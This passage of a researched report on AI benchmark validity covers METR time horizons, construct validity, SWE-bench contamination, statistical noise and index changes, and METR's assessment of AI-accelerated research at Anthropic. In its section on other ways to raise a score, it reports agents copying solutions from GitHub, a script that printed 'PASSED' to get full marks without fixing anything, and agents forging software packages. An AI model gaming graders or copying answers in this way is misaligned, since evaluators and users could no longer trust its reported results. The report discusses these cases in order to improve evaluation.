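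Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be more accurate as an index of capability than as a measure of task length in hours. The growth rate it shows is well supported for tasks of this kind, but any one model's horizon could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

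### Why an eight-hour horizon does not cover an eight-hour job

Even a perfectly measured horizon would not show which jobs AI can do. METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs.

METR measures a task's length by timing people who are new to the project, as a new employee or a freelancer hired online would be. Someone who has worked on a program for years might fix in two hours what takes a newcomer eight. A model with an eight-hour horizon would then have an even chance of finishing a task that takes that person two hours.

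Another limitation is that nearly all of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. In follow-up work METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with horizons of different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In some fields, time horizons may not be meaningful at all. Nguyen and Fithian note that human time was a poor predictor of AI success when METR tested models on understanding videos, and the same seems to be true of the Remote Labor Index. If a model is about as likely to succeed on a 50-hour project as on a five-hour one, its curve is flat, so it either never crosses 50% or crosses at a point that means nothing.

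METR's remaining reason is that most jobs do not consist of well-specified tasks that a program can mark. They involve other people, and success is often a matter of opinion. METR rates its own tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the average score is only 3.2 out of 16 and that no task scores above 8. METR found that agents did worse on the messier tasks, and much worse when reviewers judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

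A week of work is also rarely a single week-long task. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because different people could do them in parallel. Likewise, the account manager's 18 hours of weekly desk work consist of many short tasks, such as writing quotations and follow-up emails, so a model would not need an 18-hour horizon to do them.

For this kind of work, a longer horizon is useful mainly if it comes with fewer failures on short tasks. If office work followed METR's formula with a slope of 1, raising the horizon from 8 hours to 40 would cut the failure rate on one-hour tasks from 11% to 2.4%. But Opus 4.6 had a much flatter curve. Its 50% horizon was 12 hours, yet METR's formula predicted that it would fail about 20% of one-hour tasks.

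## Whether the benchmarks measure what they claim

The gap between METR's tasks and ordinary jobs is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it claims to. Psychologists often measure things they can't observe directly, such as personality, and have developed several kinds of evidence for construct validity.

A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of what it claims to measure. Taken together, AI benchmarks do badly by this standard. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that mathematics and coding account for 39.7% of benchmarking effort, while the related occupations account for 3.5% of US jobs.

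Convergent validity is agreement with other tests of the same thing. If GDPval measures the ability to do office work, another test of the same occupations should rank models in a similar order. Wan and colleagues built such a test, and its average rank correlation with GDPval was 0.67. A correlation of 1 would mean an identical order, and 0 would mean no relation.

Discriminant validity requires that a test not duplicate tests of other things. If a benchmark of banking tasks always ranked models in the same order as a physics exam, it would provide little information about banking. Zhu found that four work-like benchmarks on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard correlate almost as strongly with academic tests as with one another.

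Criterion validity is agreement with a result outside the test, such as a worker's earnings or a client's decision to accept the work. For example, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that software maintainers, who decide which changes go into a program, would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

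Many benchmark designers offer no evidence that their benchmarks measure what they claim to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers accepted an argument that the tasks were realistic as evidence. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

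Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 17.1% included at least some tasks chosen at random from a defined set. Bean and colleagues explain why the choice of tasks matters using AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model does with numbers that make the arithmetic harder.

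GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents are too recent to be in the review but would do better than most of the benchmarks it covers. Professionals supplied the tasks for all three. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also compare models with human workers, which only 32.4% of the reviewed benchmarks did.

### One factor behind twelve benchmarks

Zhu used the July 2026 copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard to test whether work-like benchmarks measure anything that other tests don't. Zhu calls four of the twelve benchmarks economic: Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, the command-line test Terminal-Bench, and two tests in which a model serves simulated customers, one set in a bank. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. The main results come from the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve.

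Factor analysis tests whether a few hidden causes could explain why many scores rise and fall together. Suppose a school gives its pupils exams in twelve subjects. If pupils who do well in one subject usually do well in all of them, a single factor, perhaps general ability, accounts for most of the pattern. If French and German marks also go together among pupils of equal general ability, there may be a second factor for languages. The method gives each exam a loading on each factor, a measure of how closely its marks follow that factor. The researcher has to guess what each factor represents from the exams that load most heavily on it.

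Models that score well on one of the twelve benchmarks tend to score well on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. To decide how many factors were real, Zhu compared the scores with tables of random numbers of the same size. The strongest factor captured as much variation as 9.5 of the twelve benchmarks, far above the 1.8 that random numbers could plausibly produce. The second captured only 0.9, less than the 1.6 that could arise by chance. Zhu had decided before the analysis to count only factors that exceeded the chance level, which leaves one.

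If only one factor is extracted, it accounts for all the variation that the benchmarks share by definition, so Zhu extracted three to measure how dominant the first one is. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation. Newer models tend to do better across the benchmarks, and release date alone explains about half of the differences between models on this factor (an R-squared of 0.505).

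Zhu then removed the date trend from each benchmark, which leaves how well a model does for its age. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but that drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval running from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Still, only one factor was larger than random numbers would produce, so the economic benchmarks do not form a factor of their own.

When Zhu kept three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one. This factor is hard to interpret as the ability to do paid work, because a test of factual knowledge loaded on it at 0.69, higher than the two customer-service tests, at 0.54 and 0.50.

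#### Predicting a hidden benchmark

Zhu also hid each economic benchmark in turn and tried to predict the models' scores on it from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77.1% of the variation in the hidden scores, while three factors calculated from the same scores explained 80.8%. The improvement of 3.7 percentage points is small, but its 95% interval, from 1.9 to 5.5 points, excludes zero.

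This result holds for linear methods, which multiply each factor by a fixed weight and add up the results. But when Zhu used tree-based methods, which sort the models into groups with a series of cut-offs, the three factors did worse than the plain average. The linear result is more credible, because the tree-based methods predicted the economic benchmarks less accurately from either input. However, Zhu had not specified in advance which method would decide the question.

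The two tests disagree because a pattern must be much stronger to count as a factor than to improve a prediction. In the school example, pupils who do better in French than their overall average suggests might also do slightly better in German. With only 96 pupils, this tendency could be too weak to distinguish from chance, so it would not count as a language factor. A teacher could still predict a pupil's German mark a little better from the French mark and the overall average than from the average alone.

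The better predictions do not show that the economic benchmarks measure something distinct. Using three factors improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks even more, by 4.8 points on average. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors, so hiding all four at once would have been a stricter test.

A general index therefore captures most of what these work benchmarks measure, at least across models that range from weak to strong. It is a poorer guide to the differences between leading models. GPT-6 Astra, for example, rated lower than its predecessor on GDPval-AA. Because release date has a large effect on scores, a buyer interested in particular strengths will learn more by comparing models released around the same time.

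The strong correlation has two possible explanations. Office work may depend on the same general ability as physics problems, or the office benchmarks may leave out what makes office work different, such as unclear requests and the need to get colleagues to agree. Comparing benchmarks cannot show which explanation is right.

#### Adjusting for the size of a model

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied scores on 19 kinds of reasoning puzzle from an older leaderboard of models with known sizes. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. An ordinary factor analysis again produced a dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variation, and larger models tended to score higher on it. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between puzzles from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains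 some of the agreement but far from all. Laboratories rarely publish the sizes of their best models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead.

Kearns then fitted a model in which size influences a set of capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. Two factors of similar importance replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41% and 36% of the shared variation. A version that left size out produced almost the same split, 41% and 37%, although Kearns presents the split as a benefit of separating size from capability. The dominant factor seems to have broken up because both versions used a transformation that stretches out scores near 0 and 100%. In Zhu's data, a similar transformation instead raised the first factor's share to 91.8%. The number of abilities a set of benchmarks appears to measure can therefore depend on the scale of the scores.

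### Benchmarks for single occupations

Wan and colleagues provide some evidence that a model's ability in a particular occupation is worth measuring separately. They covered 43 of GDPval's 44 occupations. For each one, a language model played the part of a worker and wrote 50 requests to a chatbot. Ten models answered the requests, and an AI judge compared each answer with a reference model's. In most cases, these scores predicted GDPval scores in the same occupation at least as well as general benchmarks did. The requests cost less than $1,000 to produce, while Wan and colleagues roughly estimate that GDPval's tasks cost more than $500,000.

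Ten models are too few for a precise result. In a single occupation, an observed correlation of 0.67 could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Averaging over 43 occupations adds less precision than 43 independent samples would, because the same ten models appear in every occupation. The requests also need only a written answer, whereas GDPval requires finished files.

The AI judge is another weakness. Wan and colleagues made a second set of benchmarks from real conversations with chatbots, each covering one work activity. gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, came first in 35 of the 37 benchmarks that had a clear winner, ahead of flagship models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It may have been better at all of those activities, but a judge biased toward its style would have produced the same pattern.

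Zhu, Kearns, and Wan and colleagues all compare benchmarks with other benchmarks. Benchmarks that share an error can still agree with one another, so detecting the error requires comparing them with something other than benchmarks.

### Comparing scores with accepted work and earnings

METR's comparison used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes in open-source software. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 fixes by five AI models and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, without telling them which were which. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written fixes. METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so a rate of 34% would give an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than their scores from the automatic tests.

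Some of the rejected fixes did not solve the problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which matters to maintainers because they have to work with the code for years. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since human developers can revise their work after a review and the models got only one attempt. METR expects that better prompting and feedback would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be different now.

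Adjusted approval also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. METR considers this weak evidence. When it included only the models that were the best at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

Earnings are an even more direct criterion. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports an experiment in which 300 professional translators did 1,800 tasks, either with one of 13 language models or without AI. For each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators worked 12.3% faster and earned 16.1% more per minute. The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators. A 2025 study with the same main title applied the approach to consulting, data analysis and management tasks.

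These experiments relate people's productivity to a model's training or release date, not to its benchmark scores. They suggest that newer and larger models are more useful, and such models also score higher, so the scores are probably related to productivity. But a buyer could use the release date instead of the scores to predict which models are more useful. A study could test whether a benchmark adds information by comparing two models released in the same month and checking whether people are more productive with the higher-scoring one. No such study seems to exist for GDPval or APEX-Agents.

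### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard measure of AI's ability to do software work. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, consists of problems that people had reported and fixed in 12 open-source projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own solution. A program then runs tests the model has not seen. Some of these tests rejected good solutions, so in 2024 OpenAI had engineers check 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 for the Verified version.

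In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most of the flawed tasks had tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, one test required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out.

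By this count, about 82 of the 500 tasks were very difficult or impossible to pass by skill alone, which would put the highest realistic score near 84%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included a detail from the release notes of the finished software. Those 31 tasks make up 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-month gain, although the model may not have solved all of them from memory.

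OpenAI also had GPT-5 prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find out what they had memorized. All three reproduced the original solution or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's identification number alone. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given hints, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for hints.

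OpenAI had something to gain from retiring the benchmark, because Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history. But Epoch AI, an outside group, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, and had earlier estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks contained errors.

Tests that reject good solutions make models look worse than they are, while memorised solutions make them look better. Scores also depend on the setup, and they improved significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and text limits that same month. A score of 80.9% could therefore overstate or understate a model's skill.

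OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An independent audit described in *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%.

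### Other ways to raise a score

A model with internet access can look up a solution instead of remembering it. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a leading model copied solutions word for word from GitHub, the website that hosts the projects, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of these tasks. The other 114 amount to almost 16 percentage points on the full benchmark.

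An agent can also exploit the way its work is marked. SWE-Bench Pro originally ran its tests on the same virtual computer that the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that a simple script could get full marks without fixing anything, by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". Some real agents similarly forged software packages that they could not download because they had no internet access.

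Even without such tricks, weak tests can let bad work through. *Veritas* (2026) reports that, in an audit of 66 Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks, the tests for six accepted results that the auditors had deliberately corrupted. The audit does not show that any model has used these flaws to raise its score.

Training a model on close imitations of a benchmark's tasks is harder to detect. For example, developers train coding agents on tasks in the same format as SWE-bench, with a project to change and tests to pass. This isn't cheating, and the higher score is misleading only if the model improves more on tasks in that format than on the work they represent.

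A developer can also choose which results to publish. A 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, which Kearns cites, found that selective reporting of commercial models' results had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Suppose a developer privately tests ten equally good versions of a model, and random error typically moves a score by about two points either way. If the developer publishes only the best result, that score will on average be about three points too high.

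### Private tasks, fresh tasks and repairs

OpenAI tries to prevent contamination by having experts write new tasks in private, as they did for GDPval. This protection weakens once the tasks are public, as some of GDPval's now are. If tasks stay secret, outsiders cannot check them for the kind of errors that engineers found in SWE-bench.

SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench keep adding newly reported problems. A model cannot have memorised a solution that nobody had written when its training ended. But because the problems change, scores could be higher in March than in January just because the March problems were easier. To rule this out, testers would have to run older models on the new problems as well.

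A faulty benchmark can also be repaired. Dan and colleagues did this for SWE-Bench Pro with 23 engineers, who spent 404 hours reviewing suspected faults. The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. In about half of these 480 tasks, the fault was in the marking program or the computer environment. When the team changed a task's instructions, an engineer who had not seen the original solution had to solve the task from the new text. The agents now work without internet access, and the tests run on a clean copy of the project.

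On the remaining 642 tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, and the lowest score among the eleven systems was 87.2%. Faulty tasks had caused much of the difficulty that the best models still seemed to have. The scores for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 may be slightly too high, because one of the audits examined tasks that those two models had failed, so errors that lowered their scores were more likely to be found. Blocking internet access also does not stop a model from using solutions it memorised in training. A pass means only that the code satisfied the tests, and passing code from earlier models was often not good enough for a maintainer to accept.

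Contamination may distort trends more than rankings. Zhu calculated a price index for AI from benchmark scores, then recalculated it without the benchmarks that showed signs of contamination. The ranking of models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.998), but the index's yearly movement changed by 0.49 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.6.

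## What a gain from one quarter to the next can show

A benchmark with sound, private tasks can still give a misleading picture of progress over a few months. Part of any change in the score is due to chance, and testers often change the tasks, the scaffold or the budget between measurements.

Chance matters a great deal when successes are rare. The Remote Labor Index counts each of 240 freelance projects as a success or a failure. Manus completed 6 projects and Claude Opus 4.6 later completed 10, so a difference of four projects raised the success rate by two-thirds.

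### Sampling error

If testers drew another 240 projects of the same kind, each agent would probably complete a few more or a few fewer. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. For two agents with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ on separate sets of *n*₁ and *n*₂ projects, the standard error of the difference is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂).

The standard error of the difference between Manus and Opus 4.6 is √(0.025 × 0.975/240 + 0.042 × 0.958/240), or about 1.6 percentage points. The rise of 1.7 points was therefore about one standard error. Two equally good agents would show a gap at least that large about three times in ten. Statisticians usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they rule out chance.

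The same calculation gives very different answers for later scores on the index:

| Comparison | Difference | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (6 of 240) and Claude Opus 4.6 (10 of 240) | 1.7 points | 1.6 points | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (20 of 240) and Claude Fable 5 (35 of 218) | 7.7 points | 3.1 points | 2.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (43 of 240) and Claude Opus 5.5 (51 of 240) | 3.3 points | 3.6 points | 0.9 |
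| Claude Opus 5.5 (51 of 240) and Claude Fable 5.2 (99 of 240) | 20.0 points | 4.1 points | 4.8 |

Chance would produce a gap as large as the one between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 only about once in 85 tries. But the October models could easily have ranked in a different order with other projects. Chance cannot plausibly explain Fable 5.2's lead in November, but a change in the setup or the judging still could.

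Both agents worked on the same projects, but these calculations treat the runs as independent, as if each agent had its own random sample. Testers can instead compare the agents project by project. Only projects that exactly one agent completes help show which is better. If one agent completes *b* of these and the other completes *c*, the gap between them is roughly (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*) standard errors.

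Suppose Opus 4.6 completed all six of Manus's projects and four more. Then *b* is 4 and *c* is 0, and the gap is two standard errors instead of one. The formula is rough with so few projects, so it is safer to calculate the probability exactly. Four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight, so even this best case would be weak evidence. The method helps more when there are more successes. If Fable 5 completed 38 of the 240 projects, including 15 of the 20 that Opus 4.8 completed, the gap would be 18/√28, or 3.4 standard errors. Testers need each project's result, not just the overall rates, to do this calculation.

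#### Three points on GDPval

Suppose two models have win-or-tie rates of 71% and 74% on GDPval's 220 public tasks. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is 4.3 points, so the gap is 0.7 standard errors. For a three-point gap to be twice the standard error, OpenAI would need about 1,770 tasks, more than the 1,320 in the full set. Comparing the models on the same tasks can reduce the standard error. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the standard error on the 220 tasks falls to 3.0 points, and the gap is one standard error.

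OpenAI collects nine verdicts per task for each model, 1,980 in all. The extra runs and judges reduce the noise in each task's result, but they don't enlarge the sample of office work, because nine verdicts on one stage plan still cover only one task. Treating all 1,980 verdicts as independent would wrongly give a standard error of 1.4 points, which would make a three-point gap look convincing.

The best GDPval rate rose from 47.6% to 84.9%, a gain of about nine standard errors, so none of this casts doubt on the larger gains. A gain of two or three points between successive models is much harder to interpret.

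### How the choice of scale changes the story

Progress can also appear to speed up or slow down depending on the units of the scores. In the invented example below, a model's odds of success on one-hour tasks double every quarter. The Elo column treats every task as an opponent of fixed strength. The last column uses METR's formula with a slope of 1. A model that is right half the time on one-hour tasks has a one-hour time horizon.

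| Quarter | Success rate | Odds of success | Elo gain since the first quarter | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 to 1 | – | 1 hour |
| 2 | 67% | 2 to 1 | 120 | 2 hours |
| 3 | 80% | 4 to 1 | 241 | 4 hours |
| 4 | 89% | 8 to 1 | 361 | 8 hours |

Progress is slowing when measured in percentage points, with quarterly gains of 17, 13 and 9. It is steady in Elo points, at about 120 a quarter, and accelerating in hours, with gains of 1, 2 and 4.

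When scores start low, steady improvement looks like acceleration if it is measured in percentage points. A model that starts at 2.5% and doubles its odds of success every quarter goes to 4.9%, 9.3% and 17.0%, so each gain is bigger than the last. The same steady improvement would look like a slowdown on GDPval, where scores are high, and like an acceleration on the Remote Labor Index, where they started near zero. A contrast between the two benchmarks is therefore poor evidence that freelance projects are being automated at an increasing rate while office tasks are not.

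No scale is right for every purpose. For a buyer who checks everything and redoes the failures by hand, the saving grows in proportion to the success rate, so percentage points are a sensible unit. A buyer who cannot check the work cares about the failure rate. In the example, that rate falls from 20% to 11% in the last quarter, so a nine-point gain removes nearly half the failures. Task length is also an imperfect scale, because multiplying it by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty for AI, as Nguyen and Fithian found for tasks of a few minutes.

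### An index that fell while models improved

The leading score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index fell from 64.9 in June 2026 to 53 in September because the company had changed the tests, not because the models had become worse.

On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2. It added two tests of office work, removed the saturated GPQA Diamond, moved weight towards tests with private tasks or answers, corrected some answer keys and reset the scale of its Elo ratings. Version 4.3 followed three days later. It replaced a test of customer service at a bank and upgraded the command-line test, according to the changelog on Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* page. For example, these changes lowered Claude Fable 5.1's score from 65.7 points on version 4.1.1 to 53 in the September ranking.

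A revision can also change the gap between models, so the same model can look like a trivial improvement on its predecessor in one version and a substantial one in another. GPT-6 Astra was 0.3 points ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on version 4.1.1 and 4 points ahead on version 4.2. Artificial Analysis later put the lead at 6 points.

Version 5 followed on 27 October, with two new tests and three upgraded ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the best open-weight model was now 12 points behind the leader, compared with 3 points on version 4.3. Because the tests changed, the nine-point difference doesn't mean that open-weight models lost that much ground in a few weeks. The totals alone can't show whether the harder tests separate the models better or whether open-weight models owed more of their earlier scores to tuning on public tasks.

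Artificial Analysis had good reasons for the changes, since some of the old tests were saturated and developers can tune models to public ones. The share of the index with private tasks or answers rose from 20% in version 4.1 to 60% in version 5. But turnover is high, and the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* page lists 14 retired tests or versions and nine in use. Alongside version 5, the company launched a separate Progress Index, meant to track capability over time on one continuous scale. Any such scale depends on models that were run on both the old and the new tests, as Epoch's index does.

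### Different setups and budgets

Sometimes the tasks stay the same but the newest model gets a different setup. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI changed two settings for Astra to match real use more closely, and lists no score for an older model with the same settings. OpenAI says the changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, and it would be surprising if two settings explained most of a 92-point gap. Still, measuring how much they contributed would require running Sol with the new settings.

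The setup matters more when the gap is small. On FrontierCode 1.1, a test of whether code is good enough to merge, Astra beat Sol 53.3% to 47.5% on the main set of tasks. Astra had also received instructions to follow each project's conventions, avoid unnecessary files and write "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI took these instructions from its coding product and had not optimised them for the test, but they match rather closely what the test rewards.

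Spending has a similar effect. Most recent models can work at several levels of reasoning effort, and more effort means more text and a bigger bill. Artificial Analysis published these results for version 5:

| Model configuration | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum effort | 55 | $1.27 |
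| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 35 | $0.98 |

The same model gains 23 points when its cost per task rises tenfold. The comparison between laboratories also depends on the budget. Opus 5.5 has the top score with no limit on cost, but at roughly a dollar per task GPT-6.1 Sol scores 20 points higher.

Record scores can rise partly because testers spend more. The Center for AI Safety raised the spending limits on the Remote Labor Index so that most attempts could finish, and it has not yet closely studied how the success rate changes with spending. Newer models don't always need more resources, though. In OpenAI's simulations of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes.

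### Release dates and the choice of results

Laboratories do not time their releases to the ends of quarters, so quarterly gains can vary even when models improve at a steady pace. Suppose a laboratory's models improve by four points every three months, and it releases one on 30 March, the next on 2 July and a third on 30 September. Its best public score will stay the same in the second quarter and rise by eight points in the third.

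Irregular releases also distort comparisons between companies. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a model three months newer should score about 3.5 points higher, which is more than the two-point gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models in September. Laboratories also have a model's abilities before its release date, because staff may use the model for months before customers can.

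The scores in OpenAI's announcement of Astra are the best achieved at any effort setting. Picking the best of several noisy results inflates a score, just as publishing only the best of ten versions does. When two models are compared, this bias cancels out if both get the same number of tries, but not if the older model's score comes from a single run.

Companies can also stop reporting a benchmark, as OpenAI did with its GDPval win-or-tie rate. The series then ends at its highest point, and readers cannot tell whether the next model continued the trend. However, OpenAI's table also included an unflattering result, with Astra placed below three Anthropic models on the Artificial Analysis index.

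### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Almost all of these difficulties come up in the dispute about how fast Anthropic is improving its models. METR staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities on well-specified tasks were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

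The published evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval does not account for the choice of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this last figure could be lower because AECI understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

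#### A jump or a faster pace

Anthropic's scores rose sharply with Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new family of models. An earlier analysis, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, cited leaked information that this family is larger than the Opus models and suggested that the jump might be temporary. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* similarly warned that the jump was a single data point and might reflect an unsustainable increase in training compute. If this fully explained the jump, Anthropic's scores would have risen once and then kept growing at their earlier rate.

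Rounded figures show why it is hard to tell. Suppose the index used to rise by 15 points a year and has just risen by 29, and that any jump came halfway through the year. At least three accounts fit the total:

| Account of the year | Gain after 3 months | After 9 months | After 12 months | Expected gain next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pace rose to 29 points a year | 7 | 22 | 29 | 29 |
| The pace rose to 24, with a 5-point jump | 6 | 23 | 29 | 24 |
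| The pace stayed at 15, with a 14-point jump | 4 | 25 | 29 | 15 |

The first two never differ by more than 2.5 points during the year, while the 90% interval for a single model on Epoch's index can be over three points wide. The pure jump is easier to rule out, because it implies much lower scores just before the new model arrives and much slower growth afterwards.

METR had more data to rule out a single step because Anthropic shared scores for unreleased models. METR dated these models by when most employees could use them (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models' scores alone could fit a single step, but argues that the internal models' scores do not. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

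The scores could still reflect a jump combined with a smaller change of pace. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) reports trend lines that an AI model fitted to METR's chart at dprkay's request. A jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, matched the scores quite well. Starting the faster pace ten weeks after the first Mythos model, to give researchers time to benefit from it, raised the slope to 1.69 times the old one. These are rough fits to a few noisy points, and dprkay accepts that the current pace may be about double, but on this reading the doubling is recent and the speedup for much of 2026 was closer to 1.5 times.

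A jump and a faster trend have arrived together before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared reasoning models with earlier ones and found a one-off gain, followed by progress two to three times as fast.

#### What caused the change

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This makes the larger model a less likely explanation for the new pace, but dprkay points out that it might still explain a one-time jump. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

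In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist proposes a different cause. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced large-scale training of reasoning models. Anthropic's roughly doubled only in late 2025, perhaps because it got the same boost a year later. Each company would then have sped up once, and the second doubling would be little evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. The timing fits, but similar accelerations can have different causes, and the public scores are too sparse to settle the question.

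Evidence from inside the company might settle the question, but outsiders cannot see most of it. METR states that Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to keep its confidential information from helping rival developers move faster. METR was able to list what it had left out, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, notes that the missing parts include the reasons for attributing the continuing acceleration to AI.

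The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where the pace doubles. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the company's private central estimate was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. No benchmark series could distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the early warning threshold.

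After reading METR's estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher into 2027. The case for some acceleration at Anthropic is good, since the pace rises by more than half even on the rival reading. The claim that the pace fully doubled, mainly because of AI, depends much more on METR's judgment of evidence that others can't check. The finding also concerns tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that it may not apply to more complex work.

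A single quarter would have shown far less. In the example, the index would rise by just under 4 points in a quarter at the old pace and by just over 7 at the new one. That difference is about as large as the uncertainty in one model's score, and the measured gain also depends on which model happened to come out that quarter.

### What to hold fixed

For a quarterly comparison to be informative, the testers need to keep these things the same for the older and the newer model:

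- the tasks, the marking and the version of any index
- the scaffold, tools, instructions and time limit, which usually means running the older model again
- the effort setting or the budget per task
- the rule for dating models, and whether unreleased ones count
- the number of attempts, and the rule for choosing which result to publish
- the scale, chosen before anyone has seen the results

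## Tests on an organisation's own work and records of use

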